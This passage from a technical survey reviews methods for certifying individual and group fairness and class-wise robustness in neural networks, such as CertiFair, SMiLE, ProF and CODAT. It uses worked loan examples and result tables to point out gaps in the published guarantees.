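An ordinary verifier looks for a single bad input, but it takes two people to show unfair treatment. The usual solution is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network with twice as many inputs. Both copies have the same weights. One receives $(x,a)$, the other receives $(x',a')$, and linear constraints keep every $|x_i-x'_i|$ within its tolerance. The verifier then looks for inputs with

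$$f_\theta(x,a)\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(x',a')<0.$$

Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the network is globally fair. In the loan example with zero tolerance, the two conditions hold when $a=1$, $a'=0$ and $4\le x<5$, so the verifier might return the pair with an income of \$45,000.

The doubled network has twice as many ReLUs, which can make an exact search much slower. Categorical features such as occupation add to the work, because Khedr and Shoukry run a complete verifier separately for each combination of their values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such features.

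Their "certified global fairness" is the share of these combinations, not of people, for which the verifier finds no counterexample. Their percentages for the German Credit data are consistent with a total of 81 combinations, so 92.59% means that 75 passed. The other six could contain hardly any of the applicants or a large share of them.

### Early methods with local guarantees

LCIFR ("learning certified individually fair representations", 2020) trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's data into a list of numbers, to place similar people close together. A second network makes decisions from these numbers, and certified training makes it robust to small changes in them. A verifier then checks the neighbourhood of one person's encoding at a time, so each certificate is local, covering only that person and people similar to them.

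FETA, from 2023, also works in the area around individual data points. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) lists it both among the methods that train on the data together with the worst nearby counterexamples and among those that correct the network's output when the network is used.

### CertiFair: a penalty for unequal outputs

CertiFair adds a fairness term to the training loss. Its networks turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" from 0.5 upwards. In each training step, fast linear bounds on the two-copy network give an upper limit $B(\theta)$ on the difference between the two outputs. Training then minimises

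$$(1-\lambda)\,J(\theta)+\lambda\,B(\theta),$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fairness term. After training, the complete verifier checks the result.

$B$ is meant to limit the difference between similar people, but the published formula omits the similarity condition and bounds the difference between any two people. In the loan example, the largest difference between similar people is 0.24, at an income of \$45,000. The largest difference between any two people is 0.99, between someone in group 0 with no income and someone in group 1 with \$100,000.

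Minimising this larger quantity can favour a less fair network. Removing the group term from the score makes the lender perfectly fair but lowers the largest difference by only 0.004. Halving the influence of income lowers it by 0.10 but makes the unfairness worse, because the group term then counts for more. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network with $B=0$ is fair, but with this formula, only a network that gives everyone the same output can reach zero. The useful guarantees therefore come from the verifier.

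The method still worked well in experiments on networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. The Compas dataset contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend. Two people count as similar here if they differ only in the protected attribute. Arrows show the change from ordinary training to CertiFair.

| Data | Test accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | Certified combinations |
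|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% → 82.3% | 20.8% → 18.1% | 1.8% → 97.9% |
| German Credit | 75.3% → 72.7% | 79.0% → 83.1% | 14.8% → 92.6% |
| Compas | 68.3% → 65.1% | 61.6% → 66.0% | 47.2% → 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% → 84.9% | 21.4% → 17.5% | 34.2% → 70.1% |

Accuracy fell by two to three points. On three of the data sets, some combinations remained uncertified, so those networks have no global guarantee. A version that penalises the worst loss around each training example did better on the Law School data (86.7% accuracy, with 86.5% of combinations certified) but worse on Adult and German Credit. Khedr and Shoukry suspect that the Law School network was too small to satisfy both goals.

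Training took less than 20 minutes in the slowest case. An earlier method, which solved MILPs during training, needed nine hours for a network with a single layer of 100 units.

### SMLE and SMiLE: building the limits into the network

CertiFair's verifier has to analyse the whole network. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, change the architecture so that it does not have to. A large network $h$, the backbone, computes a list of features. Two much simpler networks, $\underline h$ and $\overline h$, compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Any feature outside its limits moves to the nearer one, and a linear layer $g$ turns the result into a score:

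$$f(x,a)=g\Bigl(\min\bigl(\overline h(x,a),\,\max(\underline h(x,a),\,h(x,a))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

A solver can now check every value between the limits instead of analyzing the backbone. Anything it proves for all those values also holds for the values the backbone actually produces.

In the loan example, let the backbone compute the old score $x-5+a$, with a lower limit of $x-5.2$ and an upper limit of $x-4.6$ for both groups. Two people with the same income then always have scores within 0.6 of each other, even if the backbone has a million weights. Group 0 keeps its score of $x-5$, while group 1's score drops from $x-4$ to $x-4.6$. The actual difference is 0.4, so the proven limit of 0.6 is somewhat loose.

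SMLE handles requirements on one input at a time, and its creators left fairness for later work. SMiLE extends the approach to pairs. Its fairness requirement is

$$|f(x,a)-f(x,a')|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all }x,\,a,\,a',$$

and training has three phases:

1. Gradient descent trains the backbone and the limits on the data, with a penalty that keeps the lower limits below the upper ones.
2. A solver looks for a pair that breaks the requirement. Training adds the size of the violation to the loss and increases its weight for as long as the violation persists.
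3. After ordinary training ends, the solver keeps searching, and small weight changes remove each violation it finds. Training succeeds when the solver proves that no violating pair is left.

Each search starts with a short time limit, which doubles if the solver has neither found a violation nor ruled one out. If the solver reaches the final time limit without an answer, it still gives a proven upper bound on the largest remaining violation.

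Francobaldi and colleagues found that SMLE's training procedure failed on pairs of inputs. It repaired violations by changing only the last layer, and the limits were usually so far apart that the repairs made the network almost constant. SMiLE therefore adjusts the limits as well.

The experiments involved training five networks with different values of $\epsilon$ on each of three data sets: Compas, Law School and Crime, where the task is to predict crime rates. Race was the protected attribute. The backbone had two layers of 32 ReLUs, and the limits came from networks with only four ReLUs. All 15 networks met their requirement over the whole input space. They were more accurate than CertiFair's networks, and changing the race of people in the test set generally changed their scores less.

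However, the guarantee only limits how much the score changes, so the decision can still change. In the loan example, group 1 now needs \$46,000 and group 0 still needs \$50,000, so applicants with incomes between these get different decisions depending on their group. For Law School, $\epsilon$ ranged from 1 to 5. Around the decision threshold, a score difference of 1 can move the predicted probability from 38% to 62%, and a difference of 5 can move it from 8% to 92%. The certificate rules out a different decision only for people whose score is more than $\epsilon$ away from zero. It would be easy to flag everyone else for human review.

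SMiLE's solver calls take time. On a different task, recognising the digit zero in MNIST images with guaranteed robustness, SMiLE took 7,717 seconds on average to train, about half as long as CROWN-IBP. But CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy at every radius. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it reached 99.0%, compared with 90.6% for SMiLE.

### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun take the opposite route. Instead of training a network and then removing its unfairness, they start with a fair one and try to keep it fair:

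1. Give every weight a tiny random value, and have a verifier prove that the network's decisions do not depend on the protected attribute.
2. For each training example, keep the true protected value with probability $p$ and otherwise replace it with a random different value. This technique is called randomised response.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step, and repeat from step 2.

With $k$ possible protected values, $p=e^\gamma/(e^\gamma+k-1)$. The method sets $\gamma$ so that the effects of the protected values on the weights should cancel. According to the supporting lemma, a training step keeps the network fair if the output's derivative with respect to each weight is either the same for all protected values or sums to zero over them.

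A network with two weights exposes a gap in the proof. Let $f(x,a)=wx+va$, where $x$ is income above or below the average and $a$ is the protected attribute, +1 or −1. With $w=v=0$, everyone gets a "yes". The derivative with respect to $w$ is $x$ for both groups, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $a$, which sums to zero, so the lemma's condition holds. But the effects cancel only if $p$ is one half, which replaces the protected attribute with a coin flip.

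The effects then cancel on average, but rarely in any single step. In a batch of 64 examples, the size that Zhang and Sun use, the coin flips balance exactly only about one time in ten. When they don't, $v$ moves away from zero, and a person with an average income gets a "yes" in one group and a "no" in the other. In their theorem about a single step, Zhang and Sun claim only that the network is "expected" to remain fair, and they add a bound on the probability of large deviations. Yet in the final proposition they claim that the trained network is fair.

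They tested the trained networks by changing the protected attribute of each person in the test data and counting how often the decision stayed the same. They did not run the verifier on these networks. The table gives the percentage of unchanged decisions first and the percentage accuracy second. The networks had five hidden layers, with 64 units in the first and 4 in the last.

| Data and attribute | Ordinary training | LCIFR | Zhang and Sun |
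|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 96.4 / 83.3 | 100 / 83.1 | 100 / 83.2 |
| Bank, age | 84.2 / 89.0 | 99.9 / 88.5 | 100 / 88.5 |
| German Credit, gender | 87.0 / 75.5 | 100 / 75.0 | 100 / 75.0 |
| Compas, race | 90.1 / 72.5 | 100 / 66.4 | 100 / 67.8 |
| Health, gender | 64.1 / 80.7 | 99.1 / 80.9 | 100 / 80.7 |
| Law School, gender | 25.6 / 84.4 | 51.1 / 84.4 | 100 / 84.4 |

These are excellent results, and accuracy barely fell on any dataset except Compas. But they come from tests, so they show only that the method usually produces networks with very little unfairness. Proving that none is left would require a verifier.

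The speed comparison also leaves out the time needed to prove that the starting network is fair. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The proof took another 38 minutes on Adult and between 2 and 15 minutes on the other data sets. Verifying an ordinarily trained network is far harder. For one such network on Adult, the verifier spent 178 minutes on 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space, found violations in 15 and could not decide the other 6.

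### Repairing a finished network

Retraining is sometimes impossible, for example if a lender bought the network and has no access to the training data. Repair methods instead change the existing network as little as possible. REGLO, an early example, uses the fact that if two inputs are at most $\delta$ apart and their scores differ by more than $\epsilon$, the network must have a slope steeper than $\epsilon/\delta$ somewhere between them. It finds the linear pieces of a ReLU network that can cause such violations, then computes a small weight change that repairs them.

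ProF (Ma et al., 2026) starts from a sample of 100 people and makes the network provably fair around each of them. The first of its two steps uses interval bounds to measure how far the features before the last layer can vary among people similar to each of the 100. Gradient descent narrows these ranges while at most 500 training examples are used to keep the network accurate.

The second step solves a MILP to find the smallest change to the last layer that gives each sampled person and everyone similar to them the same decision. A binary variable for each sampled person records whether that decision is "yes" or "no". The solver picks the decisions that require the smallest overall change, whether or not they are correct.

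ProF replaces the search for the worst features with its dual, an equivalent linear problem. This avoids multiplying the unknown weight changes by unknown features, so the weight changes appear only in linear terms.

The earlier two-unit network $f(x)=1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$ shows that looser bounds force repair to change the weights more. For people similar to the one at $(4,0)$, interval bounds allow $h_1+h_2$ to reach 28, so both output weights must shrink from −0.1 to about −0.036 to guarantee all of them a "yes". ProF's linear bounds limit the sum to 19.6, so −0.051 is enough. The true maximum is 16, for which −0.0625 would be enough. In the experiments, looser bounds also led to lower accuracy.

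Ma and colleagues tested ProF on Adult, Compas, German Credit and Bank, with nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. The table shows the average share of people for whom some similar person gets a different decision.

| People checked | Before repair | After repair | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 used for repair | 9.22% | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone in the data set | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% |
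| 100,000 random points in the input space | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% |

Only the result in the first row is proved. The figures of 95.93% and 93.16%, which the paper's abstract presents as the method's generalisation, measure how much rarer unfair treatment became. They are not the percentages of people or of the input space that have a certificate. The corresponding reductions for the best competing method were 71% and 73%.

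Some results were weaker than the averages. For race in the Adult data, the share in the data set fell only from 4.15% to 1.48%. Tools that search for discrimination also found more of it than random sampling suggested. On average, the four tools found between 5% and 16% as many cases after repair as before, but one still found 74% as many in the network repaired for race.

The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. ProF is by far the fastest of these methods, but its proof covers the least.

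### Constant networks

A network that gives everyone the same answer is always individually fair, so a certificate means little without evidence that the network still distinguishes between people. Accuracy alone can be misleading because many fairness data sets are unbalanced. About three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earn \$50,000 or less, so predicting that nobody earns more gives an accuracy of about 76%. CertiFair's accuracy of 82.3% is clearly better. The starting network that Zhang and Sun verified on these data had an accuracy of 75.4%, so it probably gave nearly everyone the same answer, which would have made its fairness easy to prove.

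The results on German Credit are more suspect. Of the data set's 1,000 applicants, 700 are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and would show no discrimination. ProF's two repaired networks for these data, one for gender and one for age, fit that description: both are 69.67% accurate, and neither showed discrimination on the data set or on the random points. CertiFair certified every combination in one German Credit experiment, but accuracy fell to 66.3%.

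Khedr and Shoukry respond to this problem by reporting the share of "yes" answers, which should stay close to that of the original network. This check is sensible and takes no extra effort. Reporting this share, and accuracy, separately for people near the decision threshold would be more informative, because a fairness requirement has the most effect there.

### Who counts as similar

Under a global guarantee, even a small tolerance can force a model to ignore a feature entirely. Suppose the lender must treat any two applicants alike if their incomes differ by at most \$1,000. Someone with no income must get the same decision as someone with \$1,000, who must get the same decision as someone with \$2,000, and so on up to \$100,000. The lender can satisfy this requirement only by ignoring income. Any income threshold violates it, because applicants just above and just below the threshold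 have similar incomes but get different decisions.

Khedr and Shoukry also trained networks with positive tolerances on numerical features. On the Adult data, they certified 100% of the combinations, and accuracy was 82.3%. By the argument above, such a network's decisions cannot depend on any numerical feature that has a tolerance, except through rounding to whole numbers, and must rest on categories such as occupation. On the Law School data, they certified only 52% of the combinations, even though accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9%. The share of "yes" answers also fell, from 21.5% to 9.1%.

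One good way around this is a requirement like SMiLE's, which limits the difference in scores, so the score can still rise gradually with income. Another is a local guarantee, which applies only around selected people and so avoids the chain of comparisons. In ProF's experiments, for example, people count as similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one.

Even the strict rule, which changes only protected attributes, involves a choice. German Credit combines gender and marital status in one feature, with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married", so changing the gender may also change the marital status. A global guarantee must also cover combinations of features that no real person has, and meeting it for those combinations may reduce the network's accuracy.

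### Proxies for the protected attribute

If similar people are defined as those who differ only in protected attributes $a$, a globally fair network makes the same decision for every value of $a$. Fixing $a$ at any one value therefore gives a network that makes the same decisions without seeing the protected attributes. Deleting the protected column before training provides the same fairness guarantee without a solver, and checking the list of inputs is enough to prove it. The main comparisons for CertiFair and for the method of Zhang and Sun omit this obvious baseline.

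Deleting the column does not remove discrimination, because other features can reveal the protected attribute. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in the preprint of *CertiFair*, make this point themselves, and mention housing, criminal justice and education as areas where discrimination persists in systems that do not use protected attributes. But the strict certificate has the same weakness. Suppose the lender replaces the group in its score with the applicant's district:

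$$f(x,b)=x-5+b$$

Here $b=1$ in a district where 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live. Changing an applicant's group does not affect the score, so the network is fair by the strict definition. Yet among applicants who earn \$45,000, it approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

The two-copy encoding also accepts other definitions of similarity. If the lender lets the district vary freely between the two copies, the verifier finds the unfair pair. Unlike deleting a column, certified training can then limit a feature's influence without removing the feature, as SMiLE does. But someone has to know which features are proxies, and limiting a feature that also carries legitimate information reduces accuracy.

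Certification is also useful for networks that already use protected attributes and cannot be retrained. It does not control how often each group receives a "yes" in either case. The preprint does not establish how CertiFair's training affects such group statistics, so a lender would have to measure them separately.

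## Equal treatment of groups and classes

Acceptance rates can differ between groups even if a lender's network looks only at income. Suppose it approves everyone who earns at least \$50,000. If 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 earn that much, the acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points. In a town where both groups have the same incomes, the same network produces no gap. The gap in acceptance rates,

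$$\Delta=\bigl|P(D_\theta=\text{yes}\mid a=1)-P(D_\theta=\text{yes}\mid a=0)\bigr|,$$

therefore depends on who applies as well as on the network. An individual fairness certificate covers every pair of similar people, but it doesn't say how many such people there are. No single applicant or pair can disprove a requirement such as $\Delta\le0.05$ either, so a search for one bad input cannot settle it.

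### Proofs about a population

A verifier for group fairness also needs a probability distribution over applicants. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space into boxes and uses bounds that are fast to compute to show that the network accepts every applicant in some boxes and rejects every applicant in others. The total probability of the accepted boxes is a lower limit on the acceptance rate, and 1 minus the total probability of the rejected boxes is an upper limit.

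A common requirement is that the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate be at least 80% of the other group's. The earlier score $f(x,a)=x-5+a$ meets it if incomes in both groups are spread evenly between zero and \$100,000. Splitting at \$50,000 shows that everyone above that income gets the loan, so group 0's rate is at least 50%. Two further splits show that nobody in group 1 who earns less than \$37,500 gets it, so group 1's rate is at most 62.5%. The ratio is therefore at least 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, as required. The network still fails the individual test, because it treats two people who earn \$45,000 differently depending on their group.

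The general problem is #P-hard. Boetius and colleagues' method took less than a minute on benchmark problems that an earlier verifier had not solved in 15 minutes. The proof holds only for the assumed distribution of applicants, so it no longer applies if the applicant pool changes.

### Equal rates, equal losses and the worst group

Two groups can have equal acceptance rates and still be treated very unequally. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the lender approves exactly those who would repay in group 0 and exactly those who wouldn't in group 1. Both acceptance rates are 50%, but the approval rate among people who would repay is 100% in group 0 and zero in group 1. Equal opportunity requires the approval rate among people who would repay to be the same in both groups. Rivas and Frank (2026) prove in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that equal acceptance rates are compatible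 with any gap in equal opportunity, in either direction.

Worst-group training avoids comparing rates. Its objective, as before, is $\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and group B the other 10%, and training can reach three models:

| Model | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Worst-group loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
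| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, and worst-group training selects model 2. Requiring the two groups' losses to differ by at most 0.05 forces the choice of model 3, although both groups have lower losses under model 2.

Finding the maximum loss over groups requires no solver, because a computer can calculate each group's loss on the training data directly. But the optimality gap remains unknown, and the groups' losses may differ for people outside the training data.

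### The 2025 benchmark of constrained training

Another option is to minimise the ordinary loss subject to a limit on the gap between groups. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared algorithms for

$$\min_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|L_0(\theta)-L_1(\theta)|\le\delta.$$

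The gap in losses is a surrogate here, since acceptance rates change in jumps.

The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) adds a penalty for violating the limit and raises it for as long as the violation lasts. SSL-ALM also pulls the weights towards their recent average, which steadies training. Switching Subgradient lowers the loss when the limit appears to be met and lowers the violation when it does not. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that helps reduce both the loss and the violation. The baselines were stochastic gradient descent alone and stochastic gradient descent with a fairness penalty from the Fairret library.

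The main test used US census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000. The groups were white and non-white people, and race was not an input to the networks. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data, with gaps in percentage points. The predictive-value gap is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same prediction actually have a high income.

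| Method | Acceptance-rate gap | Predictive-value gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 19.6 | 12.2 | 20.9% |
| With Fairret penalty | 18.2 | 11.2 | 21.1% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 17.2 | 11.4 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 11.6 | 44.2 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 16.6 | 9.2 | 22.3% |
| Switching Subgradient | 20.6 | 13.2 | 21.2% |

SSL-ALM is the best compromise, but it reduces a gap of almost 20 points by only three. ALM reduces the acceptance-rate gap most but more than triples the predictive-value gap. Some of this is unsurprising because the constraint covers neither of these two gaps.

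A model that meets its limits in training can also break them on new data. In a second test, with five marital-status groups in Virginia, gradient descent with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data.

Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with guarantees for the full problem, which combines randomly sampled losses, inequality constraints and a network that is neither smooth nor convex. SSL-ALM's existing proof assumes linear constraints, Stochastic Ghost's assumes smooth functions, and Switching Subgradient's assumes functions that are close to convex.

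This was still the case in May 2026, when *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that matched or beat SSL-ALM. The paper doesn't prove that the method ends with the constraints satisfied. It also constructs a problem with one ReLU and two weights on which the method, SSL-ALM and Switching Subgradient all fail to satisfy the constraint. This can happen when a unit is dead. For example, if training must achieve $\max(0,w)\ge1$ and starts at $w=-1$, the gradient is zero, so increasing the penalty weight on the violation has no effect.

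Computing time is a smaller obstacle. With between 90 and 9,900 constraints, a pass through the data took at most 1.3 times as long as with an ordinary penalty. Later in the year, *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) presented a method with a convergence proof and tested it on a fairness-constrained classifier. But the guarantee relies on second derivatives, which a ReLU doesn't have at zero.

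### A fairness layer at the output

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, enforce the limit every time the network makes predictions. Their fairness layer takes the raw scores $z$ of a batch of people and replaces them with the nearest scores $p$ that satisfy it:

$$\min_p\;\|p-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\bar p_0-\bar p_1|\le\epsilon,$$

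where $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ are the mean scores of the two groups. This is a small convex problem, so a solver can find the exact optimum. If group 0 has scores of 1 and 3, group 1 has scores of 4 and 6, and $\epsilon=1$, the layer raises the first two by 1 and lowers the others by 1. The means move from 2 and 5 to 3 and 4. During training, gradients pass through the layer, which removes the part of each gradient that would push against the limit.

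The layer guarantees that the two groups' mean scores within a single batch differ by at most $\epsilon$. This also holds for batches of new people, because the layer stays in the network after training. It doesn't limit the gap in acceptance rates. For example, if group 0 has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and group 1 has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, both means are zero, but with a threshold of zero the network accepts 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1.

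The guarantee for many batches together is weaker. Let $q$ be group 0's overall share of the people, $d$ the most that its share in any batch differs from $q$, and $R$ the largest absolute group mean in any batch. If every batch meets the limit, the overall means satisfy

$$|\bar p_0-\bar p_1|\le\epsilon+dR\left(\frac1q+\frac1{1-q}\right).$$

The extra term disappears only if every batch has the same mix of groups. Suppose one batch has 90 people from group 0 and 10 from group 1, all with a score of 1, and another has 10 from group 0 and 90 from group 1, all with a score of 0. The two groups have equal mean scores within each batch, but across both batches the means are 0.9 for group 0 and 0.1 for group 1.

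Small batches need a different procedure, because forcing two or three people's scores together would distort them badly. For these batches, the layer allows violations but penalises them, and it raises the penalty when the gaps in past batches have been too large. Troxell and colleagues prove that the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, is at most $\epsilon$ in the limit of infinitely many batches. The result gives no bound for any finite number of batches. It also covers only the average of the gaps within batches, which is zero in the two-batch example even though the overall gap is 0.8.

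Training with the layer gave higher accuracy than adjusting the scores of a finished network. The task was to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with a limit of 0.001 on how much mean scores could differ across race and gender groups. The best network reached 91.8% accuracy with the layer and 88.8% with adjustment after training. Networks trained with a penalty strong enough to meet the limit reached about 50%, no better than guessing. The limit was extremely tight, so this result doesn't show that penalties fail at looser limits.

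The layer has two practical drawbacks. It needs each applicant's group as an input when it makes predictions, and an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch.

### Robustness and protected groups

Rivas and Frank measured how adversarial training affects the acceptance-rate gap between men and women in the Adult data. They tested robustness only with PGD attacks, so their results are not certificates. Under ordinary training, a small network's gap was 18.6 points on unaltered data and grew by 5.6 points under attack. Adversarial training cut that growth to 0.6 points but barely changed the gap on unaltered data, which was still 18.3 points.

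They then added a limit on the difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities. At a middle setting, the gap under attack fell from 18.9 to 9.6 points, and balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on high and low earners) fell from 74.2% to 71.1%. But the equal-opportunity gap switched from favouring men to favouring women, as the network went from recognising high-earning men 9.9 points more often than high-earning women to recognising them 9.8 points less often.

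### Weak and strong classes

Robustness also varies between the classes a network recognises. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Under attack, it recognised 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats, although the training data contain equal numbers of each.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 published robust networks by class. It scored each image by how far the correct class's confidence exceeded the runner-up's, then averaged the scores within each class. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four. The difference between the strongest and weakest classes' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. Two of the five networks for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, had a class that scored 0.000.

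Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to be more unequal, but this depends on how one measures inequality. A network whose scores are all near zero cannot have large differences between them. Their data also include the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score. On CIFAR-10, the five networks with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients.

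The scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't prove any class robust, although they are called certified. A network's outputs at one image cannot rule out a different decision at a nearby image, because the outputs can change arbitrarily fast as the image changes. The confidence limits cover only the error from sampling images.

### Does robust training cause the disparity?

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) claims that adversarial training creates differences in accuracy between classes. Its ordinarily trained networks had similar error rates for every CIFAR-10 class, but adversarial training raised the error on unaltered images of cats and dogs much more than on cars and ships. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) and *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead describe differences that already exist under ordinary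 training and that adversarial training makes worse. Shah and colleagues suggest that networks do poorly on cats because of the data, since the pattern recurs across training methods. But all their networks were robustly trained, so the pattern could equally come from something those methods share.

A one-dimensional example shows how both claims can be partly right. Suppose cats are at 0, dogs at 1 and ships at 5, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.6. Any boundary between 0 and 1 separates unaltered cats from unaltered dogs. Under attack, however, cats and dogs can both reach the points between 0.4 and 0.6, so no classifier can be robust for both, while ships remain separable from both. The conflict comes from the data and the size of the allowed change, but training determines which class is left unprotected. A boundary at 0.3 protects every dog and no cat, and a boundary at 0.7 does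 the opposite.

The errors on unaltered images are the best evidence that training itself causes some of the disparity between classes, since measuring them involves no attack. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) reports that adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between two classes whenever one had more training examples. Class difficulty probably explains which classes have lower accuracy, and adversarial training then increases the difference.

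### Raising the weakest class

If training affects the disparity, different training should reduce it. CODAT, the method of Zhi and colleagues, gives more weight to classes with a high loss under attack. Let $R_k$ be the average loss under attack in class $k$. The method minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}(R)+\sqrt{\eta\operatorname{Var}(R)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the weights may depart from equality. With two classes, losses of 1 and 3, and $\eta=0.25$, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75 and the objective is 2.5 instead of 2. At $\eta=0$ this is ordinary adversarial training, and at $\eta=1$ only the worse of the two classes counts.

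Zhi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 8/255. Under attack, accuracy in the weakest class rose from 18.8% to 32.3%, while average accuracy fell from 47.0% to 46.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.8% to 80.6%. An earlier method that trains on the worst class had reached 30.9% in the weakest class under attack. The figures under attack are upper limits on robustness.

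Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. A more one-sided vote provably withstands larger changes to the image. With a noise level of 0.25, a class that wins at least 90% of the votes is safe against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.32. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample.

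*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes smoothed classifiers with a penalty on the confusion matrix, the table of how often the network mistakes each class for another. The penalty lowers the table's largest eigenvalue, which limits the error of the worst class. For changes of length 0.25 at the same noise level, certified accuracy in the weakest CIFAR-10 class rose from 32% to 42%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. The best competing method reached 36% in the weakest class. Each class had only 50 test images, so the ten-point gain is five images.

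Very few results on deterministic certified training are broken down by class. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents one of the few methods that treat classes differently. The user lists which mistakes matter, such as reading one digit as another, and training uses provable margins only for those pairs of classes. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) does something similar with probabilistic guarantees. Both methods follow the user's priorities, which may not include the weakest class.

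The usual figures for the main methods, such as IBP and SABR, cover all classes together, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. They do not show how results differ between classes. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10, for example, is consistent with certifying no images in one class and about 72% in each of the other nine. The verifier has already checked each test image separately, so grouping its results by class would give the per-class figures without more solver time.

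## Budgeting the training time

Training with bounds took at most 42% longer than ordinary training on the power grids, while solving a MILP in every iteration increased training time from minutes to hours. A few measurements are enough to give a rough estimate of the training time before training starts.

### Work per training step

Let $T$ be the time for one ordinary gradient step on a batch of $B$ examples. It covers a forward pass, which computes the outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Mao and colleagues express the time the main training methods take in multiples of $T$. The last row of the table adds an exact solver that takes $S$ seconds per example. The right-hand column gives the results for $T=0.05$ seconds, $k=10$, $B=128$ and $S=1$.

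| Method | Time per step | Example (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient step | $T$ | 0.05 |
| Attack with $k$ steps | $(k+1)T$ | 0.55 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | $2T$ | 0.10 |
| Linear relaxation at the output (CROWN-IBP) | $4T$ | 0.20 |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | $(k+2)T$ | 0.60 |
| Exact solver for every example | $T+BS$ | 128.05 |

If an attack restarts from several points, $k$ is the total number of steps across all restarts. The figure for CROWN-IBP is for training with loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the whole loss at once. Without it, the method bounds the margin against each rival class separately, so the computation grows with the number of classes. Kaulen and colleagues still did not use loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it.

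For $E$ passes through $n$ examples, the total is roughly

$$\text{training time}\;\approx\;E\left(\frac nB\,cT+\frac{q\,n\,S}{P}\right),$$

where $c$ is the multiple of $T$ from the table (1 for an exact solver), $q$ is the share of examples that go to the solver, and $P$ is the number of solver processes running in parallel.

With 50,000 examples, 100 epochs and one-second solver calls, a single process takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The gradient steps add only 33 minutes. Splitting the solver calls across 32 processes would cut this to under two days, which would be practical for a well-equipped laboratory.

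But exact solver calls on image networks usually take much longer. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easy to verify. Their complete verifier still took 113 seconds per image on average for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and 5.7% of the images hit its limit of 1,800 seconds. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 images would take about 65 days, and 100 passes would take about 18 years.

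### The worst case for exact search

A network with $s$ unstable ReLUs has up to $2^s$ on-off patterns. For $s=50$ that is about $10^{15}$, and a solver that checked a million patterns per second would take about 36 years to check them all.

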